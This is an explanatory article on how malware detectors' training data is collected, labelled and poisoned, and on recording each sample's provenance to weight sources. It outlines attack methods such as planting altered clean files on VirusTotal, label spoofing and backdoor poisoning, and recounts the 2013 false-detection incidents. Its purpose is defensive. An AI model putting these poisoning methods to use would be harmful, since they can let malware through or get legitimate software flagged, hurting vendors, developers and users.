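# Tracking where malware training samples come from and weighting them by source

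## How a malware detector's training data is gathered, labelled and poisoned

A malware detector classifies files as harmful or harmless, usually before they run. Older detectors compare each file with signatures, which are hashes or byte patterns from known malware. Security vendors increasingly add a classifier built by machine learning. They train it on large numbers of files labelled malicious or benign to find measurable properties that separate the two groups. The classifier can catch malware that has no signature yet, but anyone who can add files to the training set has some influence over what the detector later flags.

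Many people can get files into a malware detector's training data. Vendors collect samples from telemetry (files and file reports that a security product sends back from customers' machines), public upload sites, feeds from partner companies, and honeypots, which are machines that a defender leaves open to attack in order to collect malware. "Source" here means one of these four channels. Tracking provenance means storing each file's source, who submitted it, when, and who supplied its label. Weighting by source means using that record to decide how much the file counts in training.

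### One file's path into the detector

VirusTotal is a website that scans each submitted file with about 70 antivirus engines and shares the results with its users. Antivirus vendors mostly keep their datasets private, but Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) described in *EMBER2024* how they built a public set of 3.2 million files from VirusTotal. They also released the code, so their procedure can stand in for a vendor's.

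The first step is to identify the program by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single byte of the file changes. Exact copies share a hash, so ten thousand uploads of the same program become one record. But two files that differ by a few bytes have unrelated hashes, so Joyce and colleagues also computed a similarity hash, which gives close values to similar files, and dropped any file that was too close to one they had already chosen from the same week.

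To label each file, Joyce and colleagues fetched the engines' verdicts within a day of the first upload and again at least 90 days later. They labelled a file malicious if five or more engines with no known relationship to one another flagged it, and benign if no engine flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after the first upload. They discarded the rest. If seven engines flag the uploaded program but three of them are built on the same licensed engine, those three count as one. That leaves five unrelated verdicts, just enough for the program to enter the dataset as malware.

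Most public research on malware detection relies on multi-engine labels, which count a file as malicious if enough antivirus engines flag it. How many is enough is a matter of judgement. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) examined a month of uploads from late 2021, when the site received about a million previously unknown files a day. On their first scan, 47% of new files counted as malicious with a threshold of one detection and 41% with a threshold of four, a difference of about 60,000 files a day. The files can be labelled without anyone inspecting them. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a chain of trust, in which the new detector depends on the engines' verdicts, and those verdicts often depend on whether a file contains some artefact that an engine already knows.

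A malware classifier is trained on the list of numbers that a feature extractor computes from each file without running it. EMBER2024 uses 2,568 numbers per file, which describe features such as the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, header fields, text strings and details of the digital signature. The training program then adjusts the classifier round by round to reduce the loss, a single number that adds up the classifier's errors over all the files. Joyce and colleagues trained a sequence of 500 decision trees on 2.6 million files, with each tree correcting the errors of those before it. Unless the vendor weights files differently, an error on a file from an anonymous uploader adds as much to the loss as the same error on a file from a long-standing partner.

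Before release, the vendor sets a threshold that keeps false alarms tolerable. The EMBER2024 classifier caught 94.48% of the malware in a later test set with a threshold that let it flag 1% of harmless files, but its makers note that many uses require a false alarm rate below 0.1%. The vendor then ships its finished classifier to customers' machines, where it is often the first check on a new file.

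A trained detector becomes less accurate as malware changes. The EMBER2024 classifier still did well on files that first appeared one to twelve weeks after its training data ended. It did worse on 75 malware families absent from its training set, although part of the measured drop reflects a much smaller share of malware in that test. Vendors therefore retrain their detectors on newly collected files, which gives an attacker who missed one cut-off another chance to get poisoned files into the training data.

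### Why vendors want so many files, and why goodware is scarce

In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), Severi, Meyer and colleagues say a vendor needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files for satisfactory detection. They say the main difficulty is goodware, the harmless software that makes up the benign class, rather than malware. Goodware includes programs that a company wrote for its own use, dozens of versions of the same popular application, and builds that differ only because the developers used another compiler. A classifier trained on too few of these raises false alarms on the rest.

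Malware, by comparison, is easy to collect, because people upload files that worry them. Van Liebergen and colleagues compared the VirusTotal feed with a large vendor's telemetry over the same month. The vendor's customers, on tens of millions of Windows devices, reported 686.5 million different files, 17 times as many as the feed contained. Yet the feed held nearly eight times as much malware, 14.8 million files against 1.9 million. The two counts rest on different tests (four engines' verdicts for the feed, the vendor's own alerts for the telemetry), but the gap is large enough to remain after a good deal of adjustment. Van Liebergen and colleagues suggest that contributors may also hold back files known to be harmless because these are more likely to contain private data.

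Harmless files are found on customers' machines, mostly on one machine each. Earlier research cited by van Liebergen and colleagues found that 94% of the files in antivirus telemetry appeared on a single device, and that harmless files outnumbered malicious ones 80 to 1 among these. The telemetry in van Liebergen and colleagues' own comparison contained only metadata, so the vendor could learn from it that a program existed but could not get a copy to train on. Joyce and colleagues published hashes, features and labels, but wrote that they are still legally unable to distribute the benign files themselves.

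Curated collections fill part of the gap. Lan and colleagues report that researchers usually take harmless Android apps from Google Play, which vets what it lists, and harmless Windows programs from Chocolatey, a moderated package repository. These sources are cleaner than public uploads but cover a narrower range of software. Neither includes, for example, an old payroll tool written for a single company. A vendor that lacks samples of such software has a strong reason to treat public uploads as harmless if no antivirus engine flags them, which lets an attacker add files to the benign class without changing any labels.

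### What poisoning is

Poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained detector makes the errors an attacker wants. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known poisoning attack took place in 2006 and targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that floods someone's inbox with spam mentioning a competitor's name. The spam filter learns to treat the name as a mark of spam and sends the competitor's genuine offers to the junk folder.

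The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker supplied. For example, 600 planted files in a set of one million make a rate of 0.06%, which is the rate per target in the main experiments of *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In a training set the size of EMBER2024's, that rate would require about 1,600 planted files. In late 2021, VirusTotal received that many new files every two or three minutes.

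Attackers differ in what they want from the errors. Some want to ruin the detector as a whole, for instance by planting so many mislabelled files that it flags half of a customer's ordinary software. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that standard accuracy measurements usually expose it. Quieter attacks leave overall accuracy alone and change the verdict on chosen files, and here Yang and colleagues separate two motives. In evasion, the attacker wants malware passed, and the vendor and its customers bear the harm. In defamation, the attacker wants a harmless program flagged, and the harm falls on the program's developer and users; a software firm might do this to a rival in the week of the rival's product launch. (NIST and many others also use "evasion" for disguising a file from a detector that is already finished, which involves no poisoning at all.)

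The two motives call for planted files in different classes. An attacker who wants malware to pass plants files in the benign class so that the detector learns to treat software resembling the malware as harmless. An attacker who wants a rival's program flagged plants files resembling that program in the malicious class. A vendor that scrutinises only its benign files is therefore still exposed to the second attack.

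A backdoor is a learned association that makes the detector let through any malware carrying a pattern the attacker chose. For example, an attacker uploads a few thousand harmless utilities that share one unusual trait, and months later the retrained detector lets through ransomware with the same trait. Unlike a targeted attack, a backdoor doesn't require the attacker to choose the malware in advance.

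Clean-label poisoning uses files whose labels are correct. The utilities in the last example are harmless and labelled as harmless, so an analyst who rechecked every label would find nothing to fix. Severi and colleagues built their backdoor this way because they believed in 2020 that labels came from pools of independent antivirus engines that an attacker could not control.

Later work has weakened that assumption. In label spoofing, the attacker alters a file so that antivirus engines mislabel it, and detectors are then trained on the wrong label. For example, if twenty engines on VirusTotal flag a harmless puzzle game, datasets that rely on their verdicts will list it as malware. Lan and colleagues introduced the term for getting harmless files labelled malicious. Yang and colleagues extended the attack to getting malicious files labelled harmless, though their trial on VirusTotal supported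 the first direction more strongly. Neither group assumed that the attacker had any access to the vendor. The attacker submits files through the public form and waits for someone to collect them. Both attacks depend on the victim trusting the engines' verdicts, so a vendor whose own analysts label part of its data has some protection that the builder of a public dataset lacks.

### Judging a file by its content or by its origin

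Most defences against poisoning are content checks, which examine the file, its features or its label for signs of tampering or error. A common one removes outliers, the samples that look unlike the rest of their class, on the assumption that a file must be unusual to change the classifier's behaviour much. Cinà and colleagues describe how attackers respond by making smaller changes, which are harder to spot but have less effect. NIST similarly concluded in 2025 that cleaning the data works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of it, and less well against stealthy attacks.

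Poisoned samples are harder to spot among programs than among photographs because goodware varies so much. Severi and colleagues found their planted files hard to detect for this reason. A few hundred odd planted files do not stand out among a million legitimate programs that are also odd, and under clean-label poisoning each planted file is correctly labelled.

An origin check looks at facts outside the file, namely its source, its submitter, the dates and the supplier of its label. For example, 600 small utilities might pass every content check, while the provenance records show that all of them came by public upload from four accounts within nine days, and that no customer's machine has ever reported one. An equally odd program might have been running on 40,000 customers' machines for three years. An attacker could have built either file, but would find it far harder to arrange the second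 history. Because attackers have much more control over a file's contents than over how it reaches the vendor, origin can help when the content looks normal. This advantage is limited, since a patient attacker can open 400 accounts instead of four.

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, a 2021 paper from Microsoft, proposed cryptographic authentication of training data in place of the then usual approach of training a second model to find the poison. More recently, *AI Data Security* (2025), issued by the NSA with the FBI and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a signed, append-only log of where data came from and how it changed, partly so that an organisation can find the source of maliciously modified data. With such a log, a vendor that discovers one planted file can look up what else the same submitter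 sent. Cinà and colleagues note that audit trails in general also make it possible to exclude such a submitter or reduce its privileges.

A file's origin is evidence about who could have tampered with it, but not proof that anyone did. The NSA guidance says something similar about content credentials, signed metadata that records the history of an image or video. The metadata gives context for judging authenticity but cannot by itself show whether the content is "true". As an invented example, suppose attackers supply one in a thousand of a vendor's public uploads and one in a hundred thousand of its partners' files. A public upload is then a hundred times more likely to be poisoned, yet 999 out of every 1,000 are still honest. Deleting all public uploads would discard those honest files too, and many might not be available elsewhere, since van Liebergen and colleagues found that fewer than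 2% of the detected files in the VirusTotal feed also appeared in a vendor's own telemetry. Files from a trusted source can also be poisoned, because a partner may have filled its feed from the same public uploads and an attacker can become a customer by buying the antivirus product.

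## Four kinds of source and who can put files into each

The four sources differ widely in how hard it is for an attacker to add files to them, and an attacker will look for the easiest one. Telemetry gives a vendor its best view of ordinary software, but the other three sources contain a much higher proportion of malware, so the vendor cannot rely only on the source it trusts most.

### Customer telemetry

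Telemetry begins when an antivirus product checks a file on a customer's machine. In the product that van Liebergen and colleagues studied, the engine sent the file's hash to a central service to look up its reputation, and the vendor kept the query. Customers had opted in, and the vendor anonymised their devices. Some vendors also collect copies of the files. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), a conference talk about Microsoft's systems, listed both samples and telemetry from customers among the inputs to the company's automated analysis.

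The vendor usually knows a fair amount about a device that reports to it, such as how long the device has run the product and what else it has reported. The vendor also learns of programs that nobody would think to upload to a public site, so telemetry is the best source of goodware, or at least of evidence about it.

Anyone can add files to the product's telemetry by installing it, which requires at most buying a licence. A planted file found on only one machine would not look strange, because most harmless files in telemetry also appear on only one machine. A vendor that ignored all such files would lose most of its goodware.

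A file that thousands of machines report is more reassuring, but only if the vendor can authenticate those machines. If each installation makes up its own identifier, one computer can pose as ten thousand. If the vendor ties each identity to a paid licence or to a key stored in the machine's security chip, every extra identity costs the attacker money. Neither measure helps much against an attacker who already controls a network of infected computers, because some of them will belong to the vendor's real customers.

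There is some evidence that vendors have worried about false telemetry, but less that attackers have used it. In 2013 Batchelder and Jia examined reports sent to Microsoft through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. They found no planted reports, but only about one in 100,000 of the company's reporting machines used Tor, and their search could not catch an attacker who used an ordinary connection. In a 2018 talk on Microsoft's own detectors, *Protecting the Protector Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Parikh mentioned artificial traffic meant to quickly build a good reputation for a digital certificate, which identifies a program's publisher.

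Pooled telemetry can also be wrong. The testing laboratory AV-Comparatives chose files for its tests using vendors' figures on how common each piece of malware was. In its *File Detection Test August 2010* (2010), it complained that some of these data seemed to be "poisoned" with many clean files reported as common malware. It removed the files and promised to investigate. The false reports may have been careless rather than deliberate, but either way they would have misled anyone who trusted the figures.

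### Public uploads

VirusTotal accepts files from anyone with a web browser. Subscribers to its file feed receive a report on every submission and can download any file submitted in the previous seven days. The report includes the time of first submission, the file names uploaders used and the antivirus engines' verdicts, but a collector can seldom tell who uploaded the file.

Many uploaders are people with a suspicious attachment or companies that submit files automatically. Others are testing their own work. Van Liebergen and colleagues found unfinished Android apps in the feed and suggested that developers were checking whether any engine would flag them. Malware authors use the site in the same way, revising a program until no engine detects it. The undetected half of the feed therefore contains a lot of goodware and some malware that was revised to avoid detection.

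Public uploads are by far the easiest source for an attacker to put files into, because uploading takes no money and no contact with the vendor. The main obstacle is volume. If a vendor picks its training files at random from a month of uploads, an attacker who wants a poisoning rate of 0.06% must supply 0.06% of everything uploaded that month. At about a million new files a day, that is about 18,000 files, which a script can send. A vendor that draws its goodware from a narrow slice of uploads, such as small signed utilities, makes the task easier because the attacker has to supply only a share of that slice.

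People's willingness to share files also skews the feed. Windows programs made up 66% of its files, compared with 51% in an earlier study of an antivirus company's own incoming files. Van Liebergen and colleagues suggested that privacy worries also keep people from uploading web pages and text files.

### Partner feeds

Security companies have long exchanged samples because no company sees all the malware in circulation. A vendor usually knows from the contract exactly who its partner is. To submit files as a partner, an attacker would have to set up a company that others trust or break into one, and either would take far more effort than an upload. But the partner that passed a file on may not know where the file came from.

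In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) traced how files move between companies. They wrote harmless but suspicious-looking programs and sent a different one to each of 30 security services, including antivirus companies, public sharing platforms and sandboxes (services that run a file in isolation to watch what it does). Each program contacted the researchers' servers whenever it ran, so they could see when a file sent to one company had reached another.

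Files spread after about one submission in six, mostly through four hub companies that took in files from others and passed them on. One file sent to a single sharing platform led to 507 recorded runs, of the file itself or of copies it had made, on networks in 36 countries. Antivirus companies mostly took files from the platforms and gave little back, but one passed its test file to a hub after about two days, which set off a new burst of activity elsewhere. The method misses files that a company stores without running. It covered services open to the public, so private exchanges between vendors may look different.

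Copies of a file that reach a vendor through different sources may share one origin. Suppose a file reaches the vendor through VirusTotal on Monday and through two partners on Thursday. If both partners took it from VirusTotal, the vendor has three deliveries but only one origin, and the partners' reputations give no extra reason to trust the file. In 2013, Batchelder and Jia saw many vendors re-share planted files that someone had uploaded anonymously. They recommended that sharing agreements require partners to attest where each sample came from. The next section covers what to store with a sample.

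Security companies mainly send one another malware, but software makers can also be partners, and their feeds supply goodware. In 2015, according to SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky Denies Faking Malware to Hurt Competitors*, VirusTotal started a project called "trusted source", in which large software makers shared data about their own programs. VirusTotal marked those files when it passed them to antivirus vendors, so that the vendors could disregard mistaken detections. To insert a file into such a feed, an attacker would have to get into the software maker's release process, which sometimes happens. The bigger weakness is coverage, because the small firms whose programs most often cause false alarms are the least likely to take part.

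### Honeypots

A honeypot collects whatever attackers send it. *Nepenthes Honeypots based Botnet Detection* (2013) describes a system whose sensors captured malicious programs and sent them to a central server, which had them scanned by products from McAfee, Symantec and Microsoft. The operator owns the sensor and knows exactly when and how each file arrived, but knows little about the sender beyond a network address, which often belongs to another victim's infected computer.

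Nobody has a legitimate reason to install software on a honeypot, so almost everything it collects is malware, and it supplies no goodware. The collection is skewed towards malware that spreads by itself over the network, because that is the kind that reaches an unattended machine. It misses most malware that reaches people through email, fake downloads or attacks on a particular company.

An attacker can insert a file by attacking the honeypot, which takes little more effort than finding it. This is most likely to contaminate the malicious class. If a vendor labels every captured file as malware without further checks, an attacker could deliver a rival's harmless program to a honeypot and have it counted as malicious. Scanning the files with antivirus engines, as in the 2013 system, makes this harder, but the label then depends on the engines.

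### What a vendor would lose by dropping public uploads

Since public uploads are the easiest source to poison, a vendor might want to stop using them. The best evidence on what it would lose comes from van Liebergen and colleagues, who collected 328 million VirusTotal reports on 235 million samples in the year to December 2021 and compared them with a large vendor's telemetry. In the last month, the only one for which they kept reports with no detections, the feed held far fewer files than the telemetry but nearly eight times as much malware. Malware made up about 37% of the files in the feed and 0.3% of those in the telemetry. A vendor that trained on the feed in its raw proportions would therefore show its classifier malware more than a hundred times as often as its customers encounter it.

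The malware was also different. Analysts group malware samples into families that share code or ancestry. The three largest families in the feed, Berbew, Dinwod and Virlock, together had 36.7 million files, about a quarter of the files that van Liebergen and colleagues could assign to a family. Most of the largest Windows families were worms and viruses that change a little with every copy, so a single outbreak can produce millions of files with different hashes.

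Van Liebergen and colleagues looked for the feed's files on customers' machines and found that the top ten families there included none of the feed's top ten. All ten were potentially unwanted programs, which are a nuisance or a risk but not plainly malicious. A group of Windows activation tools ranked first, on 2.0 million devices. Virlock had 7.9 million files in the feed but appeared on about 3,300 devices.

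Some of this gap arises because one list ranks families by number of files and the other by number of devices. The search on customers' machines also relied on exact hashes, so it would miss a virus that changes with each copy if nobody had uploaded the version on that machine. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that a family's share of the feed matches the danger it poses to customers.

A vendor that dropped public uploads would therefore lose less than the factor of eight suggests, since many of the lost files are minor variations on a few old families. It would still lose a good deal, because uploads can reveal a threat before customers meet it. Among malicious files new to VirusTotal that also turned up in the telemetry, 39% appeared on VirusTotal first. The telemetry in the study could not replace the uploads, because it contained no files to train on.

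Relying on uploads alone would be worse. The vendor had detected 11.9 million malicious files that were not in the feed. Van Liebergen and colleagues looked up a random million of them on VirusTotal, and 89% had never been submitted.

A vendor that cancelled its VirusTotal subscription would also still receive some of the same files through its partners, but under the partners' names. It seems better to take the uploads directly, mark them as uploads and give them less weight in training, as a later section explains.

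### Verdicts that vendors copy from one another

Labels pass between companies, as files do. *ClarAVy* (2025), which presents a tool that works out a sample's family from antivirus verdicts, gives three main reasons why products agree: one company licenses its engine to others, one company owns several products, or one product copies another's results. In the data behind *MalDICT* (2023), a collection of labelled malware, 11 products used BitDefender's engine to some degree.

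Licences and ownership are mostly public, so a careful vendor can allow for them. ClarAVy and EMBER2024 both count related products only once. Copying is harder to detect. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) summarises an earlier experiment in which researchers rescanned 14,000 malware samples every day for more than a year. They found five groups of engines that changed their verdicts at similar times, and some engines that changed theirs to match other vendors'.

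Several detections may rest on one engine's mistake, which weakens the multi-engine label. Galloway and colleagues warned of an "illusion of consensus". On average, 27.5 vendors flagged each of their harmless test programs as malicious. Many of those verdicts may have been independent, since the programs were designed to look suspicious, but the result shows that even a very high count does not prove a file is harmful.

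### The dispute over doctored files, 2009–2015

Antivirus companies had argued for years about copying one another's detections, and a few tested for it. In 2009 a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked the Russian company Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later more than 20 scanners flagged the file. According to Kaspersky's *On the way to better testing*, the company repeated the test in 2010 with 20 clean files it had made. It added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 again over the next few days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files.

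Kaspersky blamed the way magazines tested antivirus products. Testers used huge collections of unchecked files, so a product looked worse if it didn't flag a file its rivals flagged, even if the file was harmless. The company admitted that other scanners had influenced its own detections too.

Kaspersky accepted that some of the detections in its test probably came from rivals' overcautious rules instead of copying. It did not report how many scanners flagged the ten files it had left alone, which would have helped to distinguish the two causes. *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), by the Slovak vendor ESET, called the test "a little suspect" and pointed out that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files. But the two companies then jointly wrote Kaspersky's *Cascading false positives*, which accepted that false alarms can spread from one vendor to the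 next. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* likewise said that no vendor was immune to the problem.

Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar test but never flagged the files itself. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said they were clean. Seven products flagged them immediately, and about half of all products did a week later. Sharov's account is the only evidence for this test, but if it is accurate, the false verdicts spread without anyone deliberately making the first one.

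Somebody then began to exploit the same weakness in real attacks. Kaspersky said that in November 2012 an unknown party tricked it into flagging files from China's Tencent, Russia's Mail.ru and the Steam games platform. On 7 March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus product began to flag a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility as malicious. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, reported that the mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. They traced it to hundreds of clean files that had been altered to look suspicious and had reached Microsoft's automated systems the day before.

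The attacker needed no access to Microsoft. Batchelder and Jia counted about 300 altered clean files uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal between early March and mid-April, then about 2,000 junk files from the end of April onwards. Many vendors shared the files and added detections for them. Two of the files ended up in the August test set of AV-Test, a German laboratory that compares antivirus products. Microsoft had never seen any of the planted files in ordinary use, so checking their origin would have given reason to doubt them. These attacks misled automated systems that write signatures, but a false verdict can reach a classifier's training labels the same way.

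Other vendors had similar trouble. Yuval Ben-Itzhak, formerly chief technology officer of AVG, told Reuters that bad samples had arrived in waves, usually four times a year, for about four years until early 2013. The waves stopped after the company set up special filters and improved its detection engine. Staff at Avast, another maker of free antivirus software, found a large range of doctored network drivers.

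In August 2015 Reuters reported that two unnamed former Kaspersky employees held the company responsible. They said it had secretly tried for more than ten years to make rivals flag harmless files, most intensively between 2009 and 2013. In their account, Kaspersky researchers spent weeks or months studying competitors' products, then anonymously sent doctored copies of common software to VirusTotal. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets, and said Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, had ordered some of the attacks partly to punish smaller rivals for copying. They declined to describe any specific attack in detail.

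Kaspersky (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said that its only such experiment was the one it made public in 2010, and that it had been among the victims in 2012. Several outsiders also doubted the accusations. Liam O'Murchu of Symantec wrote that his company had investigated the attacks without finding the culprit and that Kaspersky had not been one of its suspects. John Hawes of the trade publication Virus Bulletin told SecurityWeek that a vendor would gain too little from such attacks to make them worthwhile. Sharov, a competitor of Kaspersky, also questioned the story.

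It is well established that false verdicts spread between vendors, that someone planted files on VirusTotal in 2013, and that this harmed Microsoft's customers. Kaspersky's responsibility is only an allegation based on two anonymous witnesses, and Reuters said it had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident. Kaspersky publicly complained about copying in 2010, which gave it a possible motive but also described the weakness to others. Vendors met privately in October 2013 to discuss the attacks, and according to Kaspersky nobody had identified the culprit by the time of the Reuters story.

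By 2015 security executives were telling Reuters that false alarms had become much less of a problem, partly because companies no longer took a competitor's verdict as final. Hawes had seen the same improvement in his tests. The large vendors may have stopped relying on competitors' verdicts, but some companies still trust other engines, and the label spoofing experiments of 2025 and 2026 depend on that trust.

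### The four sources compared

The costs in this table are rough judgements, not measured prices.

| Source | Sender identity | Cost of inserting a file | Coverage | Typical label source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer telemetry | A device with a reporting history, as reliable as the vendor's authentication of devices | A licence, or nothing if the product is free; more if the attacker must imitate many authenticated devices | Best view of goodware and of what the vendor's own customers meet, but often only hashes | The vendor's own detections and analysts |
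| Public upload | Usually unknown | Almost nothing | Very large supply of malware, weighted towards families that change with every copy; goodware mixed with undetected malware | Multi-engine label |
| Partner feed | The partner is known, the original sender often is not | High for an attacker who must become or break into a partner; almost nothing if the partner passes on public uploads | Mostly malware from security companies; goodware from software makers | The partner's verdict, which may copy other vendors' |
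| Honeypot | A network address, often that of another victim | Low | Malware that spreads over the network; no goodware | Assumed malicious, or an antivirus scan |

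## What to record about each sample

A vendor that wants to treat anonymous uploads differently from partners' files in training has to record how each file arrived when it receives the file. It often builds the training set months later, and it can rarely tell the source from the file itself, because a program looks the same whether a customer's machine reported it or a stranger uploaded it. These stored facts make up the file's provenance record.

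### The fields

The record starts with the file's SHA-256 hash, which identifies the exact file. It then lists, with dates, each time the file arrived, each label someone gave it, and each training set that included it.

Each time a file arrives, the vendor stores its source, which is one of the four channels, and its route through that channel, such as a web form, an API (an interface through which programs send files automatically) or a particular partner's daily delivery. The route can hint at an earlier origin. For example, VirusTotal offers a higher request rate to people who run honeypots and contribute files, according to its *API Overview*, so a public upload that came through the API may have come from someone else's honeypot.

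The vendor needs to recognise repeat submitters, but it doesn't need their names. It can replace the account, device or network address with a code made by a keyed hash, which always gives the same code for the same input and which nobody can reproduce without the secret key. An ordinary hash would be too weak because there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so anyone who obtained the records could hash every address and look for matches. If the vendor changes the key every month to protect privacy, it can no longer connect files that the same submitter sent in different months.

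The parent file is the archive, installer or email that contained the sample. If an attacker uploads one archive containing 600 programs and the vendor unpacks it without recording the parent, the programs will look like 600 unrelated submissions.

The vendor also records the submitter's apparent country, the time of arrival by its own clock, and a batch number shared by all samples in the same delivery. The next section covers how far to trust dates that others supply.

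Some of these facts will be missing. The NSA guidance treats missing metadata as a security risk in itself and suggests filling gaps from trusted reference data. That is reasonable if the vendor leaves the original field unchanged and records the inferred value in a separate entry marked as inferred, so that people can later tell it from an observation.

Here is an invented record for a small Windows utility that turned out to steal passwords. All dates are in 2026.

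| Event | Date | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| File | | SHA-256 hash beginning 3b7e90c4 |
| Sighting 1 | 3 March, 09:14 | Public upload, through VirusTotal's API; submitter V-5c1e; Netherlands; parent file unknown; batch 0303-A |
| Sighting 2 | 5 March, 02:40 | Partner feed, Partner 7's daily delivery; original submitter, country and parent file unknown; batch 0305-P7 |
| Sighting 3 | 19 March, 14:02 | Customer telemetry, hash only; device D-91ab; Germany; parent is an archive with a hash beginning a90f17d2 |
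| Label 1 | 2 April | Benign; multi-engine label, 0 of 71 engines; labelling rule 12 |
| Training 1 | 10 April | April snapshot, as benign; detector 8.1 |
| Training 2 | 11 May | May snapshot, as benign; detector 8.2 |
| Label 2 | 22 June | Malicious; analyst 14; the program sends saved passwords to a remote server |
| Training 3 | 6 July | July snapshot, as malicious; detector 8.3 |

The vendor can see from this record that two released detectors learned to treat a password stealer as goodware. A vendor with hundreds of millions of files would probably not write the training entries into each record. It could instead keep one list of files and labels for each training set and search those lists when needed.

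### VirusTotal's submission records

VirusTotal keeps a similar list of submissions. According to VirusTotal's *File submissions*, each submission object holds a date, interface, country, city, file name and source key. In the published example, someone in Paris used the API to submit a wallpaper installer on 1 July 2020. The example gives a total of 200 submissions for a single file.

Only paying subscribers can retrieve these objects. VirusTotal's *Full list of File object attritbutes* marks several summary figures as open to everyone, including the date of first submission, the number of submissions and the number of different sources. Someone without a subscription can therefore learn that a file was submitted 200 times, but not whether one submitter also sent 50 similar files that week. Access to parent files is also partly restricted. According to VirusTotal's *Information about files*,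 everyone can see which programs launched a file, but only subscribers can see which archives and emails contained it.

VirusTotal uses "source" here to mean a submitter, not a channel. The source key in the example is an eight-character code, and the documentation does not define it or specify whether it represents an account, a network address or a whole company. A subscriber can reasonably suspect a link between files that share a key, but a shared key does not identify a person, since one key could cover thousands of employees whose company submits files automatically. Different keys are also weak evidence of different people, because one attacker may have several accounts or connections.

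### Why a file needs a list of sightings

If a sample's record lists every origin, the vendor can apply any rule for choosing among them and change the rule later. If the record kept only the earliest origin, a commercial program that somebody uploaded to VirusTotal on the day of its release would permanently count as an anonymous upload, even after 40,000 customers had installed it. Keeping only the most trusted origin would be worse, because an attacker could upload a file, run it once on a computer with the vendor's product installed, and have the file count as customer telemetry.

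Sightings on a long list are not necessarily independent, since Partner 7 may have copied the invented utility from VirusTotal. Partners can also send the vendor's own files back to it. In Help Net Security's *Your threat feed is someone else’s database* (2026), the head of the GitHub team that warns software developers about malicious code packages describes how an organisation's own reports come back through shared feeds and look like independent confirmation. The team head recommends keeping a fingerprint of everything the organisation contributes and checking incoming records against it.

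A malware vendor could do this by logging the hash of each file it shares, along with the date and the recipient. The check would miss a copy that someone changed slightly on the way, unless the vendor also compared similarity hashes.

### The label's own history

A file's label can change while its hash stays the same. The label also usually comes from somebody other than the submitter. A file from a long-standing customer's machine may carry a label that the vendor took from antivirus engines on VirusTotal, and the customer's good record has no bearing on whether those engines were right. Attackers can also target labels. *Data*, an entry in the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how an attacker could poison a private dataset by altering the labels that an outside labelling service produces.

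For each label, the vendor stores the verdict, the person or system that supplied it, the date and the evidence. If the label combines verdicts from several engines, the vendor should keep each engine's verdict as well as the total. VirusTotal supplies each engine's version and last update along with its verdict. Suppose a vendor requires five unrelated engines, as EMBER2024 did, and later learns that two of the five run on the same licensed engine. It can use the stored verdicts to correct the count to four and withdraw the label without rescanning the file.

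Google, which owns VirusTotal, sells a service that attaches evidence to its labels. In Google Threat Intelligence's *Files*, a verdict comes with a list of contributing factors, such as an analyst's judgement, a sandbox result or a match with a known software distributor. Most of the factors are yes-or-no flags. A flag can show that an analyst judged a file malicious, but it doesn't include the analyst's identity or the date.

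When a label changes, the vendor should add the new label and keep the old one. If analyst 14 had overwritten the benign label in the invented record, the training entries would still show that detectors 8.1 and 8.2 learned the file as benign. But the vendor would no longer know that labelling rule 12 had caused the mistake, so it would have no reason to recheck other files labelled by that rule.

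### Protecting the record

An attacker who can edit provenance records can make a planted file look as if it came from a trusted partner. One protection is an append-only log, where people can add entries but cannot change old ones. A common way to build one is to include in each new entry a hash of the previous entry, so that if anyone edits an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one in the next entry. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate all the later hashes, so the vendor should regularly copy the latest hash to a place the log's administrators cannot write to.

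The NSA guidance also recommends digital signatures. The organisation signs the original data, and whoever revises the data signs the revision. In the invented record, analyst 14 would sign the change of 22 June with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key could check the signature. The signature doesn't help if an intruder has stolen the analyst's key, but the vendor can at least find every change signed with that key.

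Before each training run, the vendor freezes a snapshot listing the exact files and labels the run will use, and computes a single hash over the list. It stores this hash with the finished detector. If somebody flips one label between the approval of the list and the start of training, the hash no longer matches. The NSA guidance advises organisations to verify the database at the start of a training run and, if the check fails, to abort the run and audit the database for changes.

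Limiting who can write to the sample records reduces the ways to tamper with them. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks and defences, advises restricting access to training data to approved users. A vendor can also split the permissions. For example, only the collection system might add sightings and only analysts might add labels, while the training system would only need to read.

### An unaltered record can still be wrong

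These measures help the vendor detect changes to a record after it is written, but they don't ensure that the record was true to begin with. If an attacker sends a file through a rented server in the Netherlands, the vendor will record the Netherlands as the country of origin and sign the entry. An intruder who controls the collection system can also invent records of samples that never arrived, and the system will sign them like any others.

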